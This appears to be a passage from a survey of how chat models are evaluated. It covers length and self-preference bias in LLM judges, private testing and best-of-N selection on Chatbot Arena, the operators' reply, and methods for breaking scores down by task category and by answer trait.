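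Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length in several ways. With Mistral-7B as the base model, they used prompts to bring the answers to similar lengths, 184 tokens for the model trained on long answers and 197 for the one trained on the full set. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 both still preferred the model trained on long answers. Rewriting the training answers also nearly doubled the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, while the model's answers became slightly shorter. Length can't explain that gain, but better structure or a style the judge likes could.

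Training on the rewritten answers did not make the model less accurate. On tests of knowledge and reasoning that have right answers, the base model averaged 53.1 percent, the LIMA model 55.9 and the model trained on the rewritten answers 56.4. Feuer and colleagues' preference-trained models did lose some knowledge as their judged scores rose, so training towards a judge's preferences can reduce accuracy but does not always do so.

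### Learning from the judge's relatives

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the training answers, and AlpacaEval 2's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, is also an OpenAI model. If a judge favours text that resembles its own, a model trained on answers from a related model may score higher without being more useful. To separate this effect from the benefit of better training answers, researchers have to train copies of one model on answers from different model families and have judges from each family compare the copies' responses. Zhao and colleagues did not do this for the rewritten answers.

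*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raises the same problem on a larger scale. The researchers gave three copies of a 7B Cohere model the same amount of training but varied the share of data from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts against those of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
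| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

OpenAI's models take part in many Arena battles (the site's name for its comparisons). If their answers were in the training data, the judge's preference for its own model family may have contributed to the gain, but it is unlikely to account for all 26 points. Awuni and colleagues found an average family advantage of 6.7 points, though with older open models.

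The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted to the Arena without becoming better in general. MMLU is a weak test of general improvement, because LLaMA and Vicuna also scored almost the same on it, though users noticed the difference between them at once. The Arena data may have taught the model to answer real users' requests well. Human votes on prompts from other sources would be a better check.

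A high judged score doesn't require a working chat model. In 2024, researchers reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. AlpacaEval still uses the same default judge and baseline. Arena-Hard-Auto uses newer judges, but that alone doesn't guarantee that such a trick would fail. Anyone who read a few of the answers would notice it immediately.

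### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that some developers had large advantages on Chatbot Arena, even though it seems harder to exploit because visitors write new prompts every day and do the voting. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they say their own experience of submitting models led to the study.

They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The public records leave out models that developers test before release. To find these models, they used a script to collect 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, and asked the anonymous models which developer had trained them.

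They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, but only one from the small company Reka and none from academic groups. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Cohere had four, which it entered for the study. These counts are estimates, because a model may name the wrong maker. Some entries, for example, gave their name as ChatGPT but were experimental systems by the Arena's own operators. The three months also included the run-up to Meta's release of Llama 4, so Meta's count may be unusually high.

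Developers get data as well as scores from testing. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20 percent of the data from its battles. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight models combined. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, usually under a restrictive licence.) One month's prompts can help a developer prepare for the next month because some of them recur. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

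The site also showed some models far more often than others. Single models from Google and OpenAI each took part in as many as 34 percent of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3 percent for Reka's. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because each is the highest from any day and is based on only 100 to 152 sampled battles, but the gap is much too wide to be chance.

Older models largely disappeared. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the operators listed only 47 as retired. The researchers say this hurt open models most, but the difference is modest: 80 percent of proprietary models were inactive or retired, compared with 88 percent of open-weight and 89 percent of fully open-source ones. The changing mix of prompts is a bigger problem. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent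 in January 2025, and a model that left early keeps a rating based on the old mix.

### How picking the best version raises a rating

Suppose chance makes a rating 6 points too high half the time and 6 points too low the other half. A company that enters one model with a true rating of 1200 will get 1200 on average. If it enters two identical copies and publishes the better result, it gets 1194 only when both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is 0.75 × 1206 + 0.25 × 1194 = 1203, although the model is no better.

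Real rating errors roughly follow a bell curve. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The second column of the table shows how far above its true rating the highest-scoring of N identical versions would land on average. In the other two columns, the versions' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

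| Versions tested | Identical versions: gain from luck | Different versions: total gain over the average version | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 11.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 32.3 | 2.9 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 41.9 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 47.2 | 4.3 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* uses the formula standard error × √(2 ln N), which gives 17.7 points for 50 identical versions. That is more than the 14.3 in the table because the formula gives an upper bound.

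With 27 different versions, about 38 of the 42 points would remain after a new round of voting, because voters do prefer the chosen version. A competitor whose typical version is just as good, but who enters only one, could expect to lose about 55 percent of decisive votes against the chosen version. The ranking would correctly show which published model Arena voters prefer, but it would reward the company for the number of attempts as well as the quality of its work. It would also favour whatever distinguishes the chosen version, which could be better explanations or more flattery.

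The researchers tried this on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. That gap is ordinary noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Judging from the published confidence intervals, this gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did like one version more than the other.

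### The operators' reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators accepted some recommendations and disputed several of the findings.

They objected most strongly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points or more. That figure comes from a simulation, and they called its assumptions about the spread between versions arbitrary. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's figure for identical versions. The researchers' figures are also inconsistent. A summary in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions, which would require a standard deviation of about 65 points between a company's versions. The main text gives about 50 points for 20 versions, which would require about 27. The ratings of the unpublished versions would show which assumption is realistic, but they aren't public.

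LMArena also argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is true if "better" means more popular with Arena's voters. The researchers doubt that popularity there carries over to other uses, and an Arena rating doesn't measure whether it does.

LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so the results do not show a difference between them. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company can exploit this kind of noise by choosing the highest of several ratings.

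The two sides also disagree about whether all developers had the same opportunities. LMArena says any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It counted nine pre-release models from Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as from xAI or OpenAI. It also promised to state that every developer may test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear. Whether smaller developers knew they could do this remains disputed.

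The argument about the share of open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena puts the share at 40.9 percent and criticises the researchers for a figure of 8.8 percent that leaves out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper lists open-weight models (29.7 percent) and fully open-source models (8.9 percent) separately, for a total of 38.6 percent.

LMArena is right that the training experiment, which used Arena-Hard's fixed prompts and an LLM judge, did not measure performance on Chatbot Arena. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its ranking correlates closely with the Arena's, but that correlation does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. That is a legitimate reason, but the uneven sampling still gives developers of top models more data.

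The operators promised to mark retired models clearly. They also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions of a model in parallel, they would label its rating "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes after its release. If the rating combined those votes with 3,000 earlier ones, the 12.7 points of luck from 27 identical versions would shrink to 7.6. Using only the new votes would remove that luck.

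Chatbot Arena's operators did not agree to the researchers' most urgent request, which is to publish the score of every version tested. They first responded that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases, so a developer cannot simply report its highest test score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, finds this unconvincing because the developer can still choose which model to release after seeing the scores. He would like the leaderboard to show how many versions a developer tested and how the others scored. Readers could then tell a company whose models all score well from one that had one high score in 27 attempts.

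### Llama 4 Maverick

The problem was already in the news when the study appeared. In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and a version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. Willison recounts that this version was not the one Meta had released to the public, and that Chatbot Arena's operators issued what he calls a "pseudo-apology" for allowing this. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an unnamed developer that tested 27 private versions before making public one that ranked second.

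This problem differs from choosing the best of several ratings, because even a perfectly accurate rating of the experimental version would not have measured how good the downloadable model was. The experimental version fell in the ranking when LMArena corrected for style and sentiment, so part of its success came from how it presented its answers.

Under Arena's policy of April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the version tested before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires developers to give the site access to a model for at least 30 days. These rules would have barred the Maverick entry, but they still allow a developer to test many versions and release the one that voters like best.

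### From research project to business

LMArena, now a company called Arena, sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. Its first paid product, AI Evaluations, started in September 2025 and gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on the site's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that annualized revenue had reached $100 million. That figure projects recent income over a full year, and the chief executive acknowledged that Arena's revenue depends on how much customers use the service, so it is not guaranteed to recur.

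Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, nearly three times its valuation in May 2025, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. It released an Alignment Index at the same time.

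A company that ranks its own customers has a conflict of interest. Sacra's investor research note, *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, warns that people may suspect favouritism even if the scoring is sound. LMArena addressed this concern when it launched the service. In *New Product*, it promised to put paying and non-paying developers' models through the same community-driven evaluation, with no preferential treatment. It also promised to reserve a sizable portion of the sampling for public and open-source models, keep publishing key datasets, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits. The company has a commercial reason to keep its word, since a ranking that people believe is for sale would be worth little to its customers.

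Even if Arena keeps its promise of neutrality and treats every model equally in the ranking, a customer that buys a detailed analysis of what Arena's voters like and dislike can use it to improve its next model's rating. The analysis may help the customer build a better product, or it may mainly help it please those voters. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site, and paid analysis could make this easier.

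### What outsiders can tell about intent

Some critics believe developers game the rankings on purpose. Reiter (2025) writes that large developers such as OpenAI adjust benchmarks and leaderboard rules to improve their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the leading companies' participation in this as apparently willful. It also cites quick changes at the top of the leaderboard. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead the next day. The paper calls this unlikely unless Google was testing several versions at once.

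That inference is plausible, but it concerns what Google did, not why. The researchers note that developers often finish training with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and have to choose one. Asking thousands of people which they prefer is a sensible way to choose. A company could therefore test 27 versions and release the winner whether it wanted a better product or only first place.

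Data from Chatbot Arena alone cannot show whether a company put its ranking first or set out to exploit voters' tastes. Outsiders could learn more from the versions it rejected. If the company repeatedly passed over versions that did better on coding, factual accuracy and safety for one that did better only on Chatbot Arena, it clearly put the ranking first. Internal messages or training instructions could show whether it also meant to exploit those tastes.

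The Maverick case is harder to explain as ordinary product testing because voters had rated a different version from the one people could download. But this does not prove that Meta meant to mislead anyone.

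## Breaking the score down by kind of task

A new version of a model may win more votes for its writing but get worse at coding, and its overall score may still go up. Separate scores for each kind of task would show the decline. MT-Bench's developers published such scores in 2023, and newer methods identify the kinds of task automatically.

### MT-Bench's eight categories

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* gives win rates by category for four of its six models. Each figure is a model's average win rate against the other five.

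| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 61.2 | 50.9 | 39.7 | 15.1 |
| Roleplay | 67.9 | 60.6 | 39.2 | 15.1 |
| Reasoning | 49.3 | 32.6 | 20.1 | 7.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.1 | 63.8 | 18.0 | 7.5 |
| Coding | 56.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 2.1 |
| Extraction | 66.2 | 48.8 | 29.2 | 9.3 |
| Science and engineering | 76.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 6.8 |
| Humanities | 72.2 | 53.8 | 47.5 | 10.1 |

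Vicuna-13B won 47.5 percent of its comparisons in the humanities, 6 points behind GPT-3.5, but only 18.0 percent in mathematics, 46 points behind. It was therefore a reasonable substitute for GPT-3.5 in the humanities but a poor one in mathematics. Still, the four models rank in the same order in all eight categories, so an overall score would rank them correctly for any mix of these tasks, but it would not show how much the gaps between them vary.

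GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score about the same on coding, at 55.0 and 56.3 percent, although GPT-4 was clearly better when the two were compared directly. According to the paper, the scores are close because both models failed some of the hard questions. When two models both fail a question, they will probably tie, and that lowers both models' averages because these figures don't count ties as wins. (If a tie counted as half a win, the six models would average 50 percent in every category, but they don't in reasoning.)

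The direct matches between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also make up only a fifth of each model's average, which covers five opponents. If GPT-4 led by 25 points in those matches, this would add only 5 points to the gap between their averages. The actual gap is 1.3 points, so GPT-3.5 may have done slightly better against the other four models, which could easily happen by chance with ten questions.

Ties also make it risky to compare one model's figures across categories. GPT-4's lowest win rate is in reasoning, but the four models average 27 percent there, compared with 46 percent in the humanities. Reasoning questions probably produced more ties, so GPT-4's low win rate is not evidence that it was worse at reasoning than at writing.

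### Equal totals, different profiles

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks with 839,000 questions in ten languages. A language model labels each question by subject, by the skill it requires (knowledge, reasoning or judgment about values) and by whether it concerns a particular culture. The researchers tested 15 open models on about 33,000 of the English questions.

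They then picked out pairs of models whose overall accuracy differed by no more than 5 points. The median overall gap in these pairs was 1.24 points. For each pair, they also measured the gap in each subject and averaged the sizes, ignoring which model was ahead. The median of these averages was 4.70 points. Leads in opposite directions cancel in the overall score but not in this average. Chance errors don't cancel in the average either, so part of the 4.70 points is noise.

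Some differences were large enough to change the models' ranking. In 29.5 percent of the 105 pairs of models, one model did better in science and the other did better in art and sports.

The researchers also simulated tests of 1,000 questions with four mixes of subjects, including those of Chatbot Arena and MixEval. A model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 points between mixes. Some mixes are harder for every model, which explains part of this variation, but rankings also changed. A model's ranks differed significantly in 53 percent of the comparisons between two mixes, though 100 simulated tests per mix are enough to make even a small shift statistically significant. When the researchers built a test for a legal chatbot, the first two models swapped places, but four of the original top five stayed in the top five.

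BenchHub mainly measures accuracy on questions with right answers, so it offers only an analogy for why judged scores should be broken down too. If a judge rewarded the same fluent style in every subject, a model's judged scores would vary less from subject to subject than its accuracy.

### Category rankings on Chatbot Arena

Votes provide more direct evidence. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Chatbot Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. They had a language model describe the topic of each prompt, grouped similar descriptions into 400 topics, and combined these into 53 categories. They then ranked the models in each category and compared these rankings with the overall one.

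| Category | Rank correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering; home maintenance; servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web frontend | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.93 means that about 11 percent of model pairs change order, and 0.60 means that about 29 percent do.

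None of the eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues used a language model to suggest why voters had preferred these models' answers, and its explanation was that they handled structured data precisely. This is a plausible guess at the voters' reasons, but only a guess. Few prompts need such precision, so it hardly affects the overall ranking.

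Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. It ranked fourth for the accuracy of its mathematical answers, so accuracy alone does not explain its first place. When only one of two answers was correct, voters chose the correct one 74 percent of the time. When both were correct, they still picked a winner 56 percent of the time. A high rank in mathematics therefore suggests that a model answers correctly, but it does not measure accuracy directly.

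Arena now publishes its own rankings by category. As of November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its text ranking. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking by 7 points and the software and IT services ranking by 1 point. The two rankings share many votes because a third of all votes fall in the software category.

The top ten models overall were within 26 points of each other, so the first should win only about 54 percent of decisive votes against the tenth. When models are this close, a modest strength in one kind of task can move a model up several places in that category.

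### Trees of skills

MT-Bench's developers chose its categories before they wrote the questions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, instead derive categories from a benchmark's existing prompts. Their software works in four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each prompt requires, without mentioning the prompt's particular content.
2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills have similar numbers.
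3. A clustering algorithm divides the prompts into groups, then divides each group again, down to single prompts. At each step it tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates the skills most clearly.
4. A language model names each group, starting with the smallest and working upwards.

The result is a tree with broad skills at the top and narrow ones below. To find a model's weaknesses, the software starts at the top and tests whether the model's score on a branch is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. It reports the branch only if every sub-branch with enough prompts also falls below the threshold. For example, if a model does badly at algebra overall but well at simple arithmetic, the software tests the narrower skills and may report abstract algebra instead.

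The researchers tried this on 10,000 real chat prompts, using an LLM judge to compare two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The strengths and weaknesses that the software found on some of the prompts generally held on the rest and on prompts from two other collections. This suggests that the branches describe real differences between the models, not just noise in one sample.

Their most striking reversal comes from Chatbot Arena, where they ranked 64 models on every branch. On a branch about inclusive and ethical communication in sensitive contexts, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca-13B ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. A moderation tool flagged 19.5 percent of the prompts on this branch as toxic, against 4.7 percent across the site. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters chose it 87 percent of the time on this branch and 51 percent of the time overall. The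 stronger models ranked lower because they refused toxic requests.

The 87 percent may come from as few as 38 comparisons, which would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 73 to 94 percent, but even 73 percent is a clear majority. Zeng and colleagues see the result as a flaw in Arena's method, because voters rewarded the kind of answer that developers try to prevent. Someone who read only the branch's name and the ranking would draw the wrong conclusion about GPT-4.

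Developers can also use the tree to choose training data. Zeng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 128 extra training examples aimed at the weaknesses they had found in mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 48.7 to 52.4 percent. This gain was 2.5 times as large as the gain from the same number of general mathematics examples.

### A rating for every prompt

Narrow categories can have too few votes for a stable ranking. Requests for help with SQL, a language for querying databases, make up 0.6 percent of Chatbot Arena's prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. To collect that many on SQL, the site would need between 500,000 and 830,000 votes in total.

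Their method predicts ratings for each prompt from votes on other prompts. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but lets the ratings depend on the prompt z:

P(A beats B on prompt z) = 1 / (1 + e^(b(z) − a(z)))

To obtain these ratings, Frick and colleagues start with a small language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that produces a rating for each chat model. They then train the whole network on up to 1.5 million votes on 130 models, to make the actual votes as probable as possible. The trained network predicts a full leaderboard for a prompt without using any answers to it. For a group of prompts, such as a company's past requests, the software finds the single set of ratings that best fits the predicted win rates across the group.

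On 41,507 votes kept out of training, the prompt-specific ratings predicted the outcome much better than the overall ratings did. Their improvement over the overall ratings was several times as large as the overall ratings' improvement over guessing. In the clearest reversal, the network predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would be much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

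Frick and colleagues also tested the predictions live. They built a router, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating, and entered it in Chatbot Arena as if it were a single model. The best version reached 1389 points, while the best single model, Gemini-exp-1206, had 1364, a gap that corresponds to winning about 54 percent of decisive votes. The router gained by combining the models' strengths, mostly sending mathematics to o1 and creative writing to Gemini. On LiveBench, where questions have right answers, choosing models by what voters like barely improved accuracy, with the router scoring 59.3 and the best single model 59.2.

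In tests on two large categories, Chinese and mathematics, the method needed only 100 to 250 prompts to produce a ranking close to the one from actual votes. But the network had been trained on many votes in both categories. For a rare task such as joining SQL tables, the training data contains fewer similar votes, and nobody has a reliable ranking to check the predictions against.

### Is it all one general ability?

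Breaking the score down by task adds little if the same models are best at every task. Researchers check for this with factor analysis, a method from psychology that looks for a few hidden abilities behind many test results. Here, the models take the place of the people who sit the tests (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). If one factor explains most of the variation in scores, models that do well on one test usually do well on the others.

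In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reported that one factor explained 65.6 percent of the variation in scores on 12 tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors instead, which explained 33, 31 and 17 percent. It interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

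The research organisation Epoch AI analysed newer scores with a related method in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The main component explained about half of the variation. A second, much weaker component separated models good at operating computers and completing office tasks from models better at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this second component were all versions of Claude.

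These studies mostly use tests with right answers, but MT-Bench's category table allows a rough check of judged scores. If each model had the same lead over the others in every category, the models' average win rates would explain all the differences between them within each category.

| Models included | Variation explained by average win rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B | 93% |
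| GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B | 83% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 72% |

The general factor's share of the variation falls when weaker models are excluded, much as the correlations between benchmarks were lower among leading models. Part of the remaining variation is chance, since each category has only ten questions. Still, people choosing a model usually compare a few strong ones, so a large general factor across all models is less reassuring for them.

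Other factor analyses of judged answers compare traits of the answers rather than kinds of task. Feuer and colleagues analyzed GPT-4o's grades for correctness, style and three other traits, and found that one factor explained 41 percent of the variation and three together explained 64 percent. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that human ratings of a model's effectiveness and of its reasoning were too closely related to separate. Neither result shows whether a model that judges rate highly for writing will also be rated highly for coding.

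Many pairs of models can change order between benchmarks even when there is a strong general factor. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. If scores are bell-shaped, about 25 percent of pairs of models would change order between categories and 20 percent within one. The small difference supports the objection, because two mathematics tests order models differently almost as often as a mathematics test and a coding test do. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from noise or from the design of the tests. It is still worthwhile for someone choosing between two models to check the scores for their kind of task, because there is about a one-in-four chance that the order is different.

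Votes also suggest that one number per model is not enough. If a single ability decided every vote, one rating per model should predict the results of all pairings. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites work by Xing in which this did not hold for Chatbot Arena's votes. Differences between tasks could explain this, but so could differences between voters. The router's success is better evidence that the best model depends on the task, because switching between models could not have helped if the same model had been best for every prompt.

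Epoch AI also points out that a general factor does not prove a single underlying ability. Scores in mathematics, coding and writing may correlate because developers work on all three at the same time, since customers want them all. If so, the correlation would not hold for a model whose developer had neglected one of them.

### The cost of smaller categories

Splitting the votes makes each result less certain. Jung and colleagues' data average about 70 decisive votes per model in each of the 53 categories, which gives a standard error of about 6 points for a win rate near 50 percent. With 400 topics, the average falls to about nine votes and the standard error rises to 16 points. The researchers considered between 100 and 600 topics and settled on 400 as a compromise, because more topics gave more specific descriptions but made the models harder to tell apart.

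Splitting a score into many small categories also produces some impressive results by chance. Jung and colleagues measured how many standard errors separated a model's win rate in one category from its win rate elsewhere. For minimax-m1, the difference was more than 8 standard errors in mathematics as a whole and 4.16 in advanced number theory. Comparing 53 models on 400 topics takes 21,200 tests, in which chance alone would produce a difference of at least 4.16 standard errors about 0.7 times on average. The mathematics result is much too large to be luck, but the number theory result is believable mainly because the model also did well in the rest of mathematics.

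EvalTree also runs many statistical tests, and Zeng and colleagues don't correct for how many it runs. They leave it to the user to choose a stricter threshold. It is safer to find a weakness on one set of prompts and confirm it on another, as they did with the chat prompts.

The boundaries between categories are partly a matter of choice. Jung and colleagues added 10 percent of their larger categories by hand and moved 13 percent of the topics, because the automatic groups were not always coherent. When they repeated the process with different numbers of topics, 86 percent of the prompts they compared stayed in the same group, either the categories whose rankings differed most from the overall ranking or those whose rankings differed least. The areas with unusual rankings are therefore fairly stable, though a particular model's rank in one of them may not be.

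A category with a familiar name can also contain very different prompts. Chatbot Arena's mathematics category had 8,035 prompts in these data, but only 2,773 were problems with a definite answer. A student who wants correct solutions and a teacher who wants clear explanations might need scores from different parts of the category.

Jung and colleagues therefore built a tool that lets users choose categories, read sample prompts and decide how much each category counts. In their example, a team building a tutoring program for teenagers removes software development and university-level topics before ranking its models. The team then finds that one model is better at mathematics and physics while another is more consistent across subjects. But the tool adds no new votes, so each topic the team removes leaves it with less evidence for its choice.

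## Breaking the score down by trait of the answer

Category scores show where a model does badly but not what is wrong with its answers. A model that loses most comparisons on medical questions may get facts wrong, leave out warnings or write in a way that patients can't follow, and each problem needs a different fix. Some researchers therefore give the judge a list of qualities and ask for a grade on each. Others look at votes already cast and work out which qualities the winning answers had in common.

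### Grading skills separately

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method of grading answers by criterion. It uses 1,740 prompts with reference answers from 122 existing datasets and defines twelve skills.

| Group | Skills |
|---|---|
| Logical thinking | correctness, robustness (no contradictions between steps), efficiency (no needless steps) |
| Background knowledge | factuality, common sense |
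| Problem handling | comprehension, insight, completeness, metacognition (knowing what one can't answer) |
| User alignment | readability, conciseness, harmlessness |

Few prompts call for all twelve skills, so GPT-4 picks the three most important for each prompt. A judge, either a person or GPT-4, then grades the answer from 1 to 5 on each, using a written description of every grade. GPT-4 has to explain its reasoning before it gives a grade. The model's profile is its average grade on each skill. In a check of 200 prompts, people accepted 95 percent of GPT-4's choices of skills, though it is easier to accept a suggestion than to come up with the same one independently.

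To check the grades given by three LLM judges, ten people graded four models' answers to 200 prompts. The table shows the rank correlation between the human grades and the LLM judges' grades.

| Judge | One overall grade | Separate skill grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.360 | 0.424 |
| Claude | 0.352 | 0.432 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.680 |

Grading each skill separately helped every judge, but using a better judge helped far more. The reference answer also mattered more than the division into skills. Removing the reference answer lowered GPT-4's correlation from 0.680 to 0.516, while removing the descriptions of the grades lowered it only to 0.646.

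In the profiles, both the people and GPT-4 found that Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B were far behind GPT-3.5 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on logic and knowledge, but closer on the other skills. An average would have hidden this difference, which fits the earlier finding that a small set of conversations can quickly teach a model a pleasing style without improving its test results much. GPT-4's profiles were not always right, however, since on some skills it preferred GPT-3.5's answers to Bard's when people did not.

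For the 89 hardest prompts, which include chess problems and advanced mathematics, general descriptions of a good answer were too vague. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4 write up to five questions about what an answer to each prompt should achieve, removed the irrelevant ones, and had the judge grade the answer on each question. On these prompts, even the best commercial models' scores fell by up to half on some skills.

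### A rubric for every prompt

Later benchmarks give every prompt its own rubric. For each prompt in BiGGen Bench (2024), people wrote a description of every grade from 1 to 5. *SPRI* (2025), a study of tailoring principles to each prompt, reports that these rubrics made LLM judges more accurate than MT-Bench's general criteria or FLASK's skill descriptions did.

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) includes a judging prompt for this benchmark. The prompt gives the judge the rubric and a reference answer that would earn a 5. The judge must compare the tested answer with the rubric's descriptions before choosing a grade, and may not mark down a valid answer just because its wording differs from the reference. The judge still gives only one grade per prompt, so if two answers both get a 3, only its written reasoning can show whether they have the same fault.

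HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores each criterion separately. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it has 5,000 conversations about health and that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Each conversation has a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. An LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The points can give an overall score, or separate scores for seven themes, such as emergencies, and five qualities, such as accuracy and completeness.

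In a simplified, invented example, a user writes, "My mother is 74 and has had a bad headache since she fell this morning. Which painkiller should she take?" A rubric for the answer might have five items.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that she needs urgent medical attention | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Asks whether she takes blood thinners | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Warns that aspirin and ibuprofen can worsen bleeding | 5 | 0 | 5 |
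| Names a suitable painkiller and its limits | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses plain language | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** | **17** | **17** |

Both answers get 68 percent. Answer A is hard to read and leaves out a warning, but it sends the mother to a doctor. Answer B is clear and careful about drugs, but the family might follow its advice at home while she bleeds inside her skull. A developer who sees only the totals would call the answers equally good and miss that the model that wrote B needs work on recognising emergencies.

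The survey reports that the best models' average scores on HealthBench doubled within a year, but their worst-case scores were a third lower than their averages. It also reports that the models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. Worst-case scores are the lowest of several attempts at the same question, and they matter because a patient who asks once may get the bad answer. Some of the drop would occur even with a fairly steady model, because the lowest of several noisy grades is always below their average.

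### Finding the traits in the votes

A rubric covers only the qualities its writers thought of. If voters like a model because it is funny, a rubric that omits humour will not explain the model's success. Several methods therefore search the answers themselves for traits.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two models at a time. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes traits on which the answers differ. Each trait has a low and a high end, such as "formal" and "friendly". Two other language models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on the trait. They see each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as no difference. The score is +1 if the first model's answer is higher, −1 if the second model's is, and 0 if there is no difference.

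The average of these numbers measures how well the trait separates the models. If one model is friendlier on 60 of 100 prompts, less friendly on 20 and level on 20, the average is (60 − 20)/100 = 0.40. The software drops traits that average below 0.05 and traits on which the two judges agree little better than chance. It then fits two logistic regressions on the remaining traits, one to predict which model wrote an answer and one to predict which answer the voter preferred. Finally, GPT-4o looks for new traits in pairs of answers that the software matched to the wrong models, and the process repeats.

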